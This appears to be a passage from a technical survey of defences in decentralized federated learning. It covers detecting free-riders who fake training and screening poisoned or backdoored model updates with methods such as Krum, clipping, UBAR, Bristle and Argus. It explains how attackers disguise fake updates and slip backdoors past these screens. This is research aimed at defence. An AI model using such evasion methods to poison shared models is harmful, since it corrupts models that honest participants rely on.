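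These accuracies show that the server separated the two groups cleanly, but not that it labelled them correctly. Each group receives only the average of its own members' models, so free-riders would end up with a bad model even if the server had swapped the labels. This matters most when nine of the ten participants are free-riders, because the honest one is then the obvious outlier. In a separate analysis of the scores, Chen and colleagues report a threshold that separated honest participants from free-riders perfectly, though with a smaller margin when data were heterogeneous.

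This test suits decentralized learning in one respect, because the counts describe a neighbour's own training steps and the recipient can read them without knowing which average the neighbour started from. But the neighbour compiles the counts itself, and the recipient would be unable to check them against the neighbour's real change. The comparison can also fail in small groups. Chen and colleagues note that the distance measure stops working when there are about as many free-riders as honest participants, which for a participant with three neighbours means two free-riders.

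### Free-riders who start honestly

WEF-Defense adds up each participant's counts over the whole training run, so a participant can build an honest record and then stop training. Nakamura tested this with ten participants, three of whom trained honestly for two rounds and then free-rode. On MNIST, the F1 score of WEF-Defense fell to between 0.17 and 0.41, depending on the disguise and the data distribution, and many free-riders were still undetected in the last round. Using only the current round's counts helped against several disguises but hardly at all against replays.

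Nakamura also designed a stronger disguise. The free-rider divides the replay into as many parts as there are local steps, adds them one at a time with a little noise, and updates its counts after each part. Its table of counts then contains a range of values, as an honest participant's does.

The proposed remedy, S2-WEF, uses the fact that the server knows what a replaying free-rider will copy. It subtracts its own last two models, works out which parameters changed by more than the average, and so obtains the table of counts $F_g$ that a replay would produce. It then scores every participant's table $F_i$ by its resemblance to this forgery:

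$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\lVert F_i - F_g\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the pattern and the actual counts both match. Random or noisy updates don't resemble the forgery, so the server also calculates the deviation score from WEF-Defense.

The server rescales both scores by their median and typical spread, plots each participant as a point, and tries to divide the points into two clusters. If the clusters are not separated clearly enough, it flags nobody. Otherwise, it treats the cluster further from the median as suspicious, and flags all its members if at least half of them exceed the threshold for one of the two scores. The procedure assumes that fewer than half of the participants are free-riders.

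In the main tests, one of ten participants began free-riding in the third round. Across four datasets, five disguises, and similar or heterogeneous data, the F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations. The exception, at 0.86, came from heterogeneous census records, where in one of five runs the server repeatedly accused an honest participant whose counts happened to resemble the simulated forgery. When nobody was free-riding, the server wrongly flagged honest participants 8.8% of the time on the census records and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. With ten participants, that is nearly one false alarm a round on average. The server left flagged updates out of the average but still gave everyone the joint model, so a flagged free-rider faced no penalty.

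Nakamura also ran a test with only five participants, one of which was a free-rider using the new disguise. S2-WEF detected the free-rider in every round on CIFAR-10, and about 4% of its detections were false. The group was the same size as a neighbourhood with four neighbours, but all five participants started each round from the same model, which the server had sent them. In D-PSGD, a free-rider replays the difference between two of its own averages, neither of which its neighbours know. A neighbour could simulate the forgery from its own averages instead, but how well that works would depend on how similar the two participants' averages are. They differ most early in training or in a sparse network.

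### Privacy attacks as evidence of training

FRIDA, a framework by Recasens and colleagues, uses privacy attacks to look for positive evidence that a participant has trained on some data. Two of its tests use membership inference. Each round, the server sends all participants the same 100 labelled examples, called canaries, and asks them to train on these after training on their own data.

In the loss test, the server measures each returned model's error on the canaries and flags participants whose error is unusual. In the cosine test, it calculates the gradient that each canary would produce and compares its direction with that of the participant's update. It does the same for 100 examples that it did not send. Training on the canaries should make the update resemble their gradients slightly more than those of the unsent examples. If a standard statistical test finds no difference between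 the two sets of similarity scores, the server flags the participant.

The other two tests use property inference, which here means estimating the mix of labels a participant trained on from its changes to the last layer. The consistency test measures how much this estimate varies from one round to the next. The diversity test uses the fact that a fake update made from noise suggests an even mix of labels, while a replayed update suggests the mix of the whole group. The server finds the blend of these two mixes closest to the participant's estimate and measures the remaining error. A small error suggests a fake, since an honest participant's data should have peculiarities that no such blend reproduces.

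The table gives F1 scores when one of eight participants is a free-rider using Zhu's disguise. It includes a simple test of the update's length for comparison. Flagging all eight participants would score 0.22.

| Test | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, very uneven data | CIFAR-100, similar data | CIFAR-100, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Cosine | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
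| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Length of update | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, which help the diversity test. That test does best overall, but FRIDA's advantage depends on the disguise. On CIFAR-10 with similar data, the length test scored 0.98 against Lin's noisy replay, while the best of the four FRIDA tests scored 0.89. Zhu's disguise is harder for the length test because it is designed to match the length of honest updates.

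Every test except the cosine test flags a participant whose score lies more than one standard deviation from the group's average. This threshold is so low that somebody exceeds it in almost any group, and if honest scores follow a bell curve, about a third of honest participants do. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem in a small neighbourhood. Among three scores, none can be more than 1.41 standard deviations from the average, and among four the limit is 1.73, so a threshold of 2 would never flag anyone in groups of these sizes.

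The cosine test checks each participant separately, so it avoids this problem. Among 100 participants holding similar data, its F1 score against Zhu's disguise was 0.93 with 10 free-riders, 0.94 with 20 and 0.97 with 40. Recasens and colleagues also found that a free-rider can pass the cosine test by training only on the canaries, although the loss test still catches it.

The membership tests work much worse when honest participants add noise for differential privacy. With one free-rider among eight, the cosine test then scored between 0.20 and 0.25, about the same as flagging everyone. The property tests still worked against Fraboni's disguise, scoring 0.97 or 0.98, but the diversity test scored only 0.16 to 0.39 against Lin's noisy replay. The property tests are therefore robust to the noise in only some disguises, although Recasens and colleagues describe them as robust to such noise.

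A participant in D-PSGD could send canaries to its neighbours, but it would soon run out. The experiments used 100 new canaries in each round, or 10,000 over 100 rounds, while each participant held only 4,000 examples. Participants would also reveal data to their neighbours and do extra work for them. Honest participants normally went through the canaries three times, so four neighbours with 100 canaries each would add 30% to a round of training on 4,000 examples. The participant should also give each neighbour different canaries, because otherwise a free-rider could wait for another neighbour's model, copy it, and pass the test. The cosine test and both property tests need the change in the neighbour's model, so the participant must know which model the neighbour started from. The loss test needs only the model that the neighbour sent, but it has to compare several neighbours.

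### How varied an update is

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* proposes a score that needs no canaries or other test data. It measures how widely a participant's changes to the last layer are spread over the classes that the model can recognise. The server puts the changes in a matrix $M$ with one row per class, multiplies $M$ by its own transpose, and divides the result by the sum of its diagonal. The eigenvalues $p_1, \dots, p_C$ of this matrix then add up to 1 and show how the change divides among $C$ independent directions. The score is their entropy:

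$$S = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j \log p_j$$

If the whole change lies in one direction, $S$ is 0. If it is spread evenly across ten directions, $S$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The server weights each update by its score when averaging, so participants with more varied updates count for more. It does not set a threshold or label any participant a free-rider.

The main experiments compared these weights with the accuracy each participant reached by training alone. With five participants and various kinds of uneven CIFAR-10 data, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.97. With 100 participants and handwriting divided by writer, it was only 0.35. A second version, which also measures how well each update agrees with the group's, raised the correlation for handwriting to 0.40.

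The score measures breadth, and a fake can be very broad. Independent random numbers spread evenly in all directions, so pure noise scores close to the maximum. A replay combines the work of participants with different labels, so it should score well on both this measure and the agreement measure. An honest participant whose examples all belong to one class scores near zero. The method may be a fair way to rank participants who really train, but on its own it would give high scores to the standard disguises.

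The entropy calculation uses one update at a time, so it needs no server. But a participant running it would need to know its neighbour's starting model, and would lose most of the comparison that makes the scores meaningful as weights.

### Signatures that expose copies

The check for copied models comes from a system without a central server, described in *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020). Participants train models and also compete to add blocks to a shared ledger, a process called mining. Both tasks use computing power, and mining earns rewards. A lazy participant can copy someone else's update, add noise to hide the copying, and spend the saved computing power on mining.

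To catch such copies, each participant adds a secret sequence of noise-like numbers, as long as the model, to its update before sending it. When other participants' updates arrive, it calculates how strongly each one correlates with its sequence. A high correlation means somebody has copied its model. The participant can then publish its sequence so that others can repeat the calculation, and they may ignore the copier from then on.

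The signature can be small because the calculation combines evidence from every parameter. Suppose a model has 200,000 parameters, the update's values have a standard deviation of 0.001, and the signature adds or subtracts 0.0001 at random from each value. The owner multiplies each value in a suspect update by the sign of the signature at that parameter, then averages the results. The average is about 0.0001 for a copied update and typically about 0.0000022 for an unrelated one, so the copy's average is about 45 times larger. If the copier adds noise as large as the update, the ratio is still about 32. Ma and colleagues want the secret to be harder to discover than the model is to train, so that removing it would take more work than training honestly.

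Each participant runs this check itself, without a server or a comparison between several neighbours. But only the owner of a signature can recognise it. In Ma and colleagues' network, everyone receives every update, so the owner always sees the copy. In D-PSGD, a free-rider linked to A and B could send A's model to B and B's model to A. Neither would find its own signature until they compared what they had received.

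Averaging also puts neighbours' signatures into honest participants' models. If an honest participant gives each neighbour's model a weight of 1/4, its next model contains a quarter of each neighbour's signature, which in the example above still stands out by a factor of about 11. The owner must therefore distinguish a full-strength signature, which indicates a copy, from a weakened one, which is normal. A free-rider who sends the average without training it produces the same weakened signature as an honest participant, so the check cannot catch this simplest kind of free-riding in decentralized learning.

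### Partial effort and small datasets

The free-riders in these experiments mostly do no training in the rounds they skip. A real free-rider could do some training and still avoid most of the computation. If it skips whole rounds, a detector that evaluates each round separately can still work. Nakamura let a different participant free-ride in each round, and the F1 scores stayed at 0.96 on the census records and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Skipping part of the work within every round is harder to detect. A participant that takes two training steps when the protocol requires ten sends a real but smaller update, and an honest participant whose slow computer runs out of time might do the same.

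A free-rider can also train properly but on very little data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation* simulates one that trains on copies of a few examples. Because it performs every step of real training, its counts of changed parameters are real. Its label mix can stay steady from round to round, and it can train on canaries as well as any other participant. Copying the examples also hides how small the dataset is from anyone who judges by the amount of computation. Lin and colleagues considered a related free-rider, which trains on unrelated data because it has none of the right kind. They expected a server to catch it easily by testing the model on held-out examples. Open networks that pay for training similarly score an update by how much it lowers the error on chosen data. An ordinary participant could try this too, but it may have too few spare examples to notice a small shortfall.

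Tests of usefulness can mistake honest participants for free-riders, because some honest participants contribute little. Chen and colleagues suspected that their detector had less room for error on heterogeneous data because some honest participants held poor data, and they noted that such participants may contribute hardly more than free-riders. A small clinic that owns 40 scans and a large hospital that owns 4,000 but trains on only 40 can send equally useful updates. If the two sets of 40 scans are similar enough, the updates will be nearly the same, and neighbours could tell the two participants apart only by finding out how much data the hospital had held back.

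## How does a participant screen out poisoned updates on its own?

A participant can screen its neighbours' updates for poisoning with two kinds of tests. Distance tests measure how far an update lies from a reference, such as the participant's own model or the other updates. They take little compute and need no data, but they only measure how unusual an update's numbers are. Behaviour tests measure how well a model that uses the update performs, but only on the data the participant holds.

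### Krum

The best-known distance test comes from work on learning with a central server. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average of updates is safe, because a single attacker who knows what everyone else will send can make the average take any value. Choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others also fails if there are two attackers. One sends an extreme update to shift the average of all the updates, and the other sends an update equal to the shifted average.

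Their rule, Krum, leaves distant updates out of the calculation. Suppose there are $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are bad. The participant measures the distance between every pair and gives each update $\theta_j$ the score

$$s(j) = \sum_{k \in C_j} \lVert \theta_j - \theta_k \rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\theta_j$. It selects the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant called MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, which keeps more of the honest participants' work.

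Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires $n > 2f+2$, where $n$ is the total number of updates and $f$ the number of bad ones, so tolerating one bad update requires at least five updates in total. Honest updates must also be random draws around the same true gradient, without too much scatter. With five updates and one attacker, their formula requires the typical honest deviation to be less than about 24% of the gradient's length. When data are heterogeneous, each participant's updates scatter around a different gradient, which violates the requirement that honest updates share one.

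Guo and colleagues adapted Krum to decentralized learning in 2020. Each participant scores its neighbours' models instead of gradients, and averages the best-scoring one with its own model. The participant must still supply a value for $f$, which *PoCQ* (2026) argues conflicts with a peer-to-peer setting. As *PoCQ* also points out, Krum keeps no record of anyone's behaviour and excludes nobody, which means it rejects updates without identifying cheaters.

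Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Their version adds up the distances to $n-f-1$ other updates, one more than the original, and requires only that fewer than half of the updates be bad ($n > 2f$). They show that the squared distance between the result and the honest average is at most a constant times the variance of the honest updates. With three honest updates and one bad one, that constant is at most 8.7 for Krum and 5.8 for a MultiKrum that averages three updates.

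### Clipping towards one's own model

ClippedGossip, also called self-centered clipping, uses the participant's own model as the reference. The participant shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau_i$, as described earlier, and averages the results with the usual mixing weights:

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} W_{ij}\left(\theta_i^{t+1/2} + \text{clip}\big(\theta_j^{t+1/2} - \theta_i^{t+1/2},\, \tau_i\big)\right)$$

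With clipping, bad neighbours that hold a combined weight of $\delta$ can move the participant by at most $\delta\tau_i$ in one round, whatever they send. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for the same operation. Clipping also keeps the average of the honest models unchanged if each pair of honest neighbours uses the same radius and mixing weight, because the two then move towards each other by equal amounts.

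He and colleagues also changed the local training step. Each participant follows a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, instead of only the latest gradient. This smooths out the randomness of individual batches, so honest updates vary less and an attacker has a harder time passing off a poisoned update as normal variation.

The radius is hard to choose because a small one slows the exchange between honest participants, while a large one lets malicious participants do more damage. He and colleagues derive a value from theory, but in practice they estimate it from the distances to the closest neighbours, which gives a slightly smaller radius. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes a later method that discards the furthest neighbours and clips the rest, using a threshold that participants can compute in practice.

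The main tests under attack, from 2022, used networks of nine or ten honest participants and two attackers, with MNIST data that differed between participants. ClippedGossip did best under all four attacks. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, came second.

### Four updates, screened three ways

Suppose each model has two parameters. A participant holds (1.0, 2.0) after local training, and two honest neighbours send (1.3, 2.0) and (1.0, 2.6). The average of these three honest models, which a perfect screen would recover, is (1.1, 2.2). A third neighbour sends a bad update, (4.0, 6.0).

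In Bareilles and colleagues' version of Krum, each update's score is the sum of its two smallest squared distances to the others. The honest updates score 0.45, 0.54 and 0.81, and the poisoned one scores 43.85. Krum selects the participant's own model, (1.0, 2.0), which is 0.22 from the honest average. MultiKrum averages the three lowest-scoring updates, which gives exactly the honest average. The original Krum would use only one distance per score, so the two closest updates would tie for the lowest.

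With a clipping radius of 0.5, the participant keeps (1.3, 2.0) unchanged, moves (1.0, 2.6) to (1.0, 2.5), and moves the bad update to (1.3, 2.4). The average of all four models is then (1.15, 2.225), with an error of 0.06, compared with 1.20 for plain averaging.

Now suppose the third neighbour sends (1.3, 1.6), which is wrong but closer to the participant's model than the honest update (1.0, 2.6). MultiKrum keeps it and discards the honest update, and clipping shortens the honest update but not the bad one.

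| Rule | Error with (4.0, 6.0) | Error with (1.3, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| Krum | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| MultiKrum, averaging three | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Clipping, radius 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Every screen does better than plain averaging when the attack is obvious and worse when it is subtle. With honest updates spread as widely as in this example, the bounds by Bareilles and colleagues would allow even larger errors, about 0.9 for Krum and 0.8 for MultiKrum.

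*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) makes a related case for averaging when participants hold heterogeneous data and attackers train on wrong labels. It draws on earlier research in which plain averaging withstood such attacks better than rules designed to be robust.

### Comparing loss with and without an update

A participant can avoid relying on distance by testing what an update does. It calculates the average of the models with and without neighbour $j$'s update, and compares the two on examples that it has set aside:

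$$I_j = L_i(\bar\theta_{\text{with } j}) - L_i(\bar\theta_{\text{without } j})$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on participant $i$'s examples. If the loss is 0.42 with the update and 0.35 without it, $I_j$ is 0.07 and the participant rejects the update. *BRISTLE* (Verbraeken, 2021) describes an early method of this kind, Reject on Negative Influence, which discards every model that makes the result worse. A simpler test compares the loss of the neighbour's model with that of the participant's own.

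These tests can reveal an update that ruins the model, even if it is close to the honest updates, but they can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test examples. Pan and Tang tested a backdoor in a network of 20 participants that classified sentences from medical abstracts. Under plain averaging, the backdoor's success rate rose from 39% to 59% as the share of attackers grew from 10% to 30%. Accuracy on clean sentences stayed at about 71%, so a participant watching its loss would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

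### UBAR: distance, then loss

Guo and colleagues combined the two families in UBAR, which an earlier version of their paper called MOZI. The participant first measures the distance from its own model to each neighbour's and keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the neighbours, the closest ones. It then runs the surviving models on a random batch of its own training data and keeps those whose loss is no higher than its own model's:

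$$L_i(\theta_j) \le L_i(\theta_i)$$

If no model passes the loss test, the participant keeps the one with the lowest loss. It averages the models it has kept, mixes the result with its own model, and takes its training step. The distance filter saves computation by leaving fewer models for the loss test, which can catch bad updates that are close to the participant's own model. Both steps use that model as the reference. An attacker cannot shift it directly, as it could shift the average or median of the neighbours' models, but updates accepted in earlier rounds have already influenced it.

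The 2020 experiments used 30 honest participants. Each pair was linked with a probability of 0.4, so each participant had about a dozen honest neighbours. Guo and colleagues added enough attackers to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network and measured the accuracy of the worst honest model. All participants held similar data, either MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Without attackers, UBAR converged to slightly better models than plain averaging.

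UBAR trained successfully at every share of attackers tested, whether they sent random models, reversed the signs of their parameters or designed their updates to look honest. Krum withstood the random models until attackers made up half the network. Under the other two attacks, every method except UBAR failed at 50%. UBAR was also faster than Krum because it does not compare neighbours with each other. Combining the models took UBAR 0.55 seconds a round, compared with 4.36 for Krum and 0.05 for plain averaging.

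These results depend on favourable conditions. All participants used a $\rho$ of 0.4, which was safe because the experiments kept the share of malicious neighbours below 60%. Guo and colleagues suggest that a participant who knows nothing about its neighbours could keep only the closest one. The loss test also works only if a good model performs well on the participant's own data, which is reasonable to expect only when all participants hold similar data.

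Lie He and colleagues tested a case where that assumption fails. Their network had no attackers and consisted of two tightly connected groups joined by a single link. One group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. UBAR, the geometric median and the trimmed mean (which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging) all got stuck at 50% accuracy. A participant at the link received only one model from the other group, which looked like an outlier, so nothing about the missing digits got through. ClippedGossip learned as fast as plain averaging because it shortened the unusual update instead of discarding it.

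Adding a second link between the groups did not help the three methods that were stuck. Averaging the updates in small random batches before screening them helped the trimmed mean but barely helped the others. All the methods exceeded 50% only with both changes.

### Bristle: distance, then performance class by class

Verbraeken designed Bristle for participants who hold data from different classes. In his measurements, the average distance from one participant's model to a malicious model lay between its distances to two honest models, so distance alone could not reliably separate malicious models from honest ones. Bristle therefore uses distance only to decide which models to test first.

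The participant divides the received models into three equal groups by their distance from its own model. It then draws candidates from these groups in shares set by $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. The closest group supplies a share of $(1-\alpha)^2$, the middle one $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and the furthest $\alpha^2$, so a higher $\alpha$ favours more distant models. Verbraeken used an $\alpha$ of 0.4, which gives 36%, 48% and 16%, so some distant models still reach the next step.

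In that step, the participant calculates an F1 score for each class it knows, using at least ten examples per class that it never trains on. Training on them would make its own model look better than it is, which is a problem in UBAR because it tests models on training data. The participant rates each received model as a whole by the average of its three best class scores minus their standard deviation. It accepts the model's parameters for a known class only if they score at least as well as its own. Accepted parameters get more weight in the parameter average when their class score and the model's overall rating are higher.

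When a participant has too few examples to test a class, it judges a neighbour's parameters for that class by how well the neighbour's model does on the classes the participant can test. Verbraeken acknowledges that an attacker can exploit this with a model that performs well on those classes and badly on the others.

Restricting changes to particular classes requires all participants to share the same earlier layers, so Bristle starts from a network already trained on similar data and updates only its last layer. In the 2021 experiments, the network was first trained on handwritten letters, and ten participants, all linked to each other, then trained their copies on MNIST digits. In the heterogeneous tests, each participant held images of four of the ten digits.

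Without attackers, Bristle reached 90% accuracy on these uneven data in 55 training iterations and plain averaging in 65, while Krum and UBAR did not reach satisfactory accuracy. With attackers, Bristle's accuracy settled at about 95%. When the data were also uneven, Bristle was 2.3 times as accurate as the most resilient alternatives. UBAR resisted the attacks but recognised only the digits in each participant's own data, which limited its accuracy to about 40%.

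Verbraeken gave the other methods the same pre-trained network, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But Bristle could test up to 30 models per iteration and the experiments had only ten participants, so its distance step probably removed little. The results are therefore mainly evidence for testing each class separately. Verbraeken also assumed that examples of the same class were similar across participants, which would not hold for two hospitals whose scanners make the same disease look different.

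Sparse networks were harder. When each of 100 participants was linked to only 2% of the others and had as many attackers as honest neighbours, no method achieved satisfactory accuracy. When each was linked to 5%, Bristle and Krum did quite well.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

These methods have done worse in more recent experiments, particularly against backdoors. *BackDFL* (2026) compared many attacks and defences in decentralized learning and found that self-centered clipping was the weakest defence overall, with an average backdoor success rate of 68.5%. A backdoor can evidently enter a model through a series of changes that are each within the clipping radius.

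The benchmark also includes BALANCE, a newer distance test. As *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) explains, a participant using BALANCE accepts a neighbour only if

$$\lVert \theta_j^t - \theta_i^t \rVert \le \gamma_0\, a^t$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. The radius starts at $\gamma_0$ and shrinks every round, since honest models should become more alike as training proceeds. The table shows the highest backdoor success rates that *BackDFL* reports for UBAR and BALANCE, as ranges over three attacks.

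| Defence | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous data | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 13–80% | 23–82% | about 5% | 7–40% |
| BALANCE | 49–73% | 50–86% | 8–47% | 46–57% |

UBAR almost eliminated all three backdoors on traffic signs when participants held similar data, but two of them still succeeded more than 70% of the time on CIFAR-10. Heterogeneity generally weakened the defences, but *BackDFL* attributes these failures mainly to other causes, since some defences that failed on CIFAR-10 worked on traffic signs even though participants held similar data in both cases. UBAR's lowest accuracies on heterogeneous traffic-sign data were also below BALANCE's (80% to 83%, compared with 87% to 91%), perhaps because UBAR rejected more honest neighbours whose data differed.

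Pan and Tang tested Krum and the trimmed mean on traffic signs in networks of 20 participants. When 30% of the participants were attackers and the network had a few highly connected participants, backdoors succeeded 60% of the time under plain averaging, 67% under Krum and 27% under the trimmed mean. Each figure is the mean of only three runs, which varied considerably, so Krum may not be worse than plain averaging, but it clearly gave no protection. The trimmed mean was less effective on the medical sentences, where the backdoor still succeeded 46% of the time.

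Keeping a history helps against attackers who use small biases. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) reports that, with 20% of participants attacking this way, a method that tracks each participant's behaviour over many rounds reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for Krum. Krum evaluates each round separately, so it cannot detect that the same neighbour is always slightly off in the same direction.

A history can also mislead the participant who keeps it. *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) describes a reputation score that falls when a neighbour's update lies far from the median of the neighbourhood. If several malicious neighbours send similar updates, the median moves towards them and they earn good reputations. Bouhaddi and Adi therefore have the participant check whether its own loss remains high even though the updates agree closely and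 most neighbours have good reputations. If so, it relies mainly on its own model for a while, though the check would not reveal a backdoor.

Distance tests can also waste network traffic, even though their arithmetic is simple. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) points out that UBAR, BALANCE and similar methods must download each neighbour's full model before they can reject it. It proposes comparing short numerical summaries first, so that a participant downloads only the models that pass.

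### What evasive attacks exploit

Distance tests rely on harmful updates lying further from the reference than honest ones. An attacker can stay within the normal range of honest updates and still do harm by pushing in the same direction every round. Suppose random batches shift one parameter of an honest update by about 0.1 in either direction. Over 100 rounds these shifts largely cancel, and their sum is typically about 1. A constant bias of 0.05 is smaller each round but adds up to 5, minus whatever honest training corrects. Momentum and long memories help because they reduce the random shifts or make the constant bias visible.

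A distance also gives little information about which behaviour has changed, because it adds up differences over all the parameters. Many harmless changes can produce the same total as a few important ones. Behaviour tests avoid this problem, but they rely on harm showing up on the tester's own examples. A later section discusses whether any test can avoid both limitations.

Other attacks exploit the lack of a server. Honest participants' models stay similar only because neighbours keep averaging them. A malicious participant can weaken this effect by sending each neighbour a model close to that neighbour's own but slightly further from the other participants' models. Each message looks harmless because its recipient can't compare it with the others. He and colleagues tested such an attack on ClippedGossip in the network of two groups. As the attackers' weight increased, the average of all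 the honest models became worse than the average within either group, because the two groups were learning different solutions.

Both kinds of attack are harder to screen out when participants hold different data, because each participant then has to accept a wider range of honest updates. An attack that Verbraeken designed against the trimmed mean had little effect when all participants held similar data, but it considerably reduced the accuracy of the same methods when the data was uneven. Bareilles and colleagues' error bounds are also proportional to the spread of the honest updates. A better rule can only partly compensate, because with three honest updates and one bad one, no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.7 times that spread.

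An attacker can also drive honest models apart more easily when participants hold different data, because local training already pulls the models in different directions. Participants with similar data train similar models even if they exchange little information, but when their data differ, only averaging keeps the models together, and the attacker only needs to weaken its effect. A stricter screen can make this worse by blocking honest exchange, as happened with the two groups of digits even without an attacker.

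## Does it help when neighbours compare their suspicions?

A participant with three neighbours receives only three updates a round, but each of those updates also goes to other participants. If the recipients compare what they find, each has more evidence than it could collect alone. In *Dynamic behavior assessment protocol for secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, Khan, Gomes and Svetinovic (2023) tried a simple version of this, in which participants rate the quality of each other's gradients to catch those who change their behaviour for personal gain. They report that the other participants removed the offenders within two rounds, even when offenders made up 40% of the network.

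A bad rating is hard to interpret because the neighbour who gives it may be lying or may hold different data. In Argus, which Biswas and colleagues published in May 2026, neighbours exchange the suspected backdoor triggers they have each found, which are more specific than ratings.

### How Argus compares triggers

Suppose participant $i$ receives an update from its neighbour $j$. It first searches the model for a backdoor by itself. For every label $y$ that the model can output, it looks for a small change to an image that would make the model choose $y$. The search starts from the gradient

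$$\nabla_x\,\big[f(x)_y - f(x)_z\big]$$

where $x$ is one of $i$'s own images, $z$ is its true label, and $f(x)_y$ is the model's score for label $y$. The gradient shows how each pixel would have to change for the model to favour $y$ over $z$. Participant $i$ averages it over a few images (at most one per class in the experiments) and refines the resulting pattern in three to five steps. If adding the pattern makes the model assign label $y$ to more than half of the test images, $i$ flags the update. Biswas and colleagues adapted this search from DeTrigger, a detector for federated learning.

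Before rejecting a flagged update, participant $i$ asks $j$'s other neighbours, who received the same model, what they found. Each replies with either its own reconstructed pattern or a message that it found nothing suspicious. Participant $i$ rejects the update if at least $\kappa$ of these patterns match its own. In most of the experiments, one match was enough ($\kappa = 1$).

To compare two patterns, $i$ keeps the strongest 5% of pixels in each and calculates their structural similarity. This standard measure from image processing compares small windows instead of single pixels and equals 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, two patterns match if they score at least 0.42. Biswas and colleagues chose this threshold before training by generating 10,000 pairs of random, blotchy patterns and taking the score that only 1% of pairs exceeded. The average random pair scored about 0.2.

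Neighbours tend to find the same pattern when a trigger is real, because the trigger comes from the model. If an attacker has trained its model to react to a square in the bottom right corner, the search tends to end up in that corner regardless of whose images it starts from. Heterogeneous data can cause false alarms, but these depend much more on the observer. If an honest $j$ has mostly photographs of ships, many different small changes are enough to make its model classify an image as a ship. The search finds one of these changes, depending on the observer's images, so two neighbours usually find unrelated patterns.

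### What the comparison adds

The main tests used 16 participants with three neighbours each. Two participants were attackers, who added a small square to about 30% of their training images and changed the labels. The table gives clean accuracy followed by the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes. The last row shows results for an ideal defence that knows who the attackers are.

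| Defence | CIFAR-10, strong heterogeneity | CIFAR-10, moderate heterogeneity | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 78.0 | 43.2 / 72.4 | 69.4 / 99.8 | 28.3 / 46.9 |
| MultiKrum | 41.5 / 17.8 | 47.4 / 15.1 | 73.2 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 |
| Argus | 45.6 / 6.9 | 53.3 / 1.7 | 72.8 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 0.0 |
| Attackers known | 48.4 / 0.1 | 54.7 / 0.1 | 73.5 / 0.0 | 48.2 / 0.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from comparing suspicions. Biswas and colleagues also tested a version that rejects every update flagged by the local search. It stopped the backdoor, but under strong heterogeneity it rejected 82% of all updates, and accuracy was 13 points below that of the ideal defence. Even when participants held similar data, it rejected 43.5%. When neighbours compared their suspicions, the rejection rate under strong heterogeneity fell to 14%, about the same as for the ideal defence.

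The attackers' behaviour probably made MultiKrum look better than it would against a more careful attack. They ignored everything they received to preserve the backdoor, so their models drifted away from the others. MultiKrum's distance test detects this drift, while Argus doesn't depend on it. When participants held similar data, MultiKrum even did slightly better than Argus, with an attack success rate of 0.1% compared with 1.6%.

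The similarity threshold has some room for error. In a single run with moderate heterogeneity, raising it from 0.42 to 0.57 increased the backdoor's success rate only from 2.9% to 5.7%, but at 0.72 the rate reached 47.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 raised the share of rejected updates from 13.3% to 37.7% and reduced accuracy by ten points.

Exchanging patterns adds almost no communication. On CIFAR-10, the data a participant sent per round grew from 59.25 to 59.32 megabytes. But the search requires a lot of computation, because a participant repeats it for every neighbour and every possible label. Compared with no defence, a round took 3.7 times as long on FEMNIST, which has 62 labels, and 9 times as long on TinyImageNet. Participants did little training per round in these experiments, so the relative slowdown would be smaller in a system with more training per round.

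### Fifty rounds of testing

A participant tests every neighbour in every round, so even a low error rate produces many errors. On CIFAR-10, Argus rejected 1.1% of honest updates. If rounds were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm about a given honest neighbour in 50 rounds would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.011)^{50} \approx 0.42$$

A participant with three honest neighbours would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. If participants ejected a neighbour at the first alarm, they would soon break up an honest network.

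Rejecting individual updates without ever ejecting the sender does not work well either, because the few updates that get through are enough to sustain a backdoor. Biswas and colleagues simulated a single attacker whose neighbours rejected three quarters of its updates, and the backdoor still reached an average success rate of 34%. In another run, the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, and the next 80 rounds of honest training lowered the success rate by only 30 percentage points.

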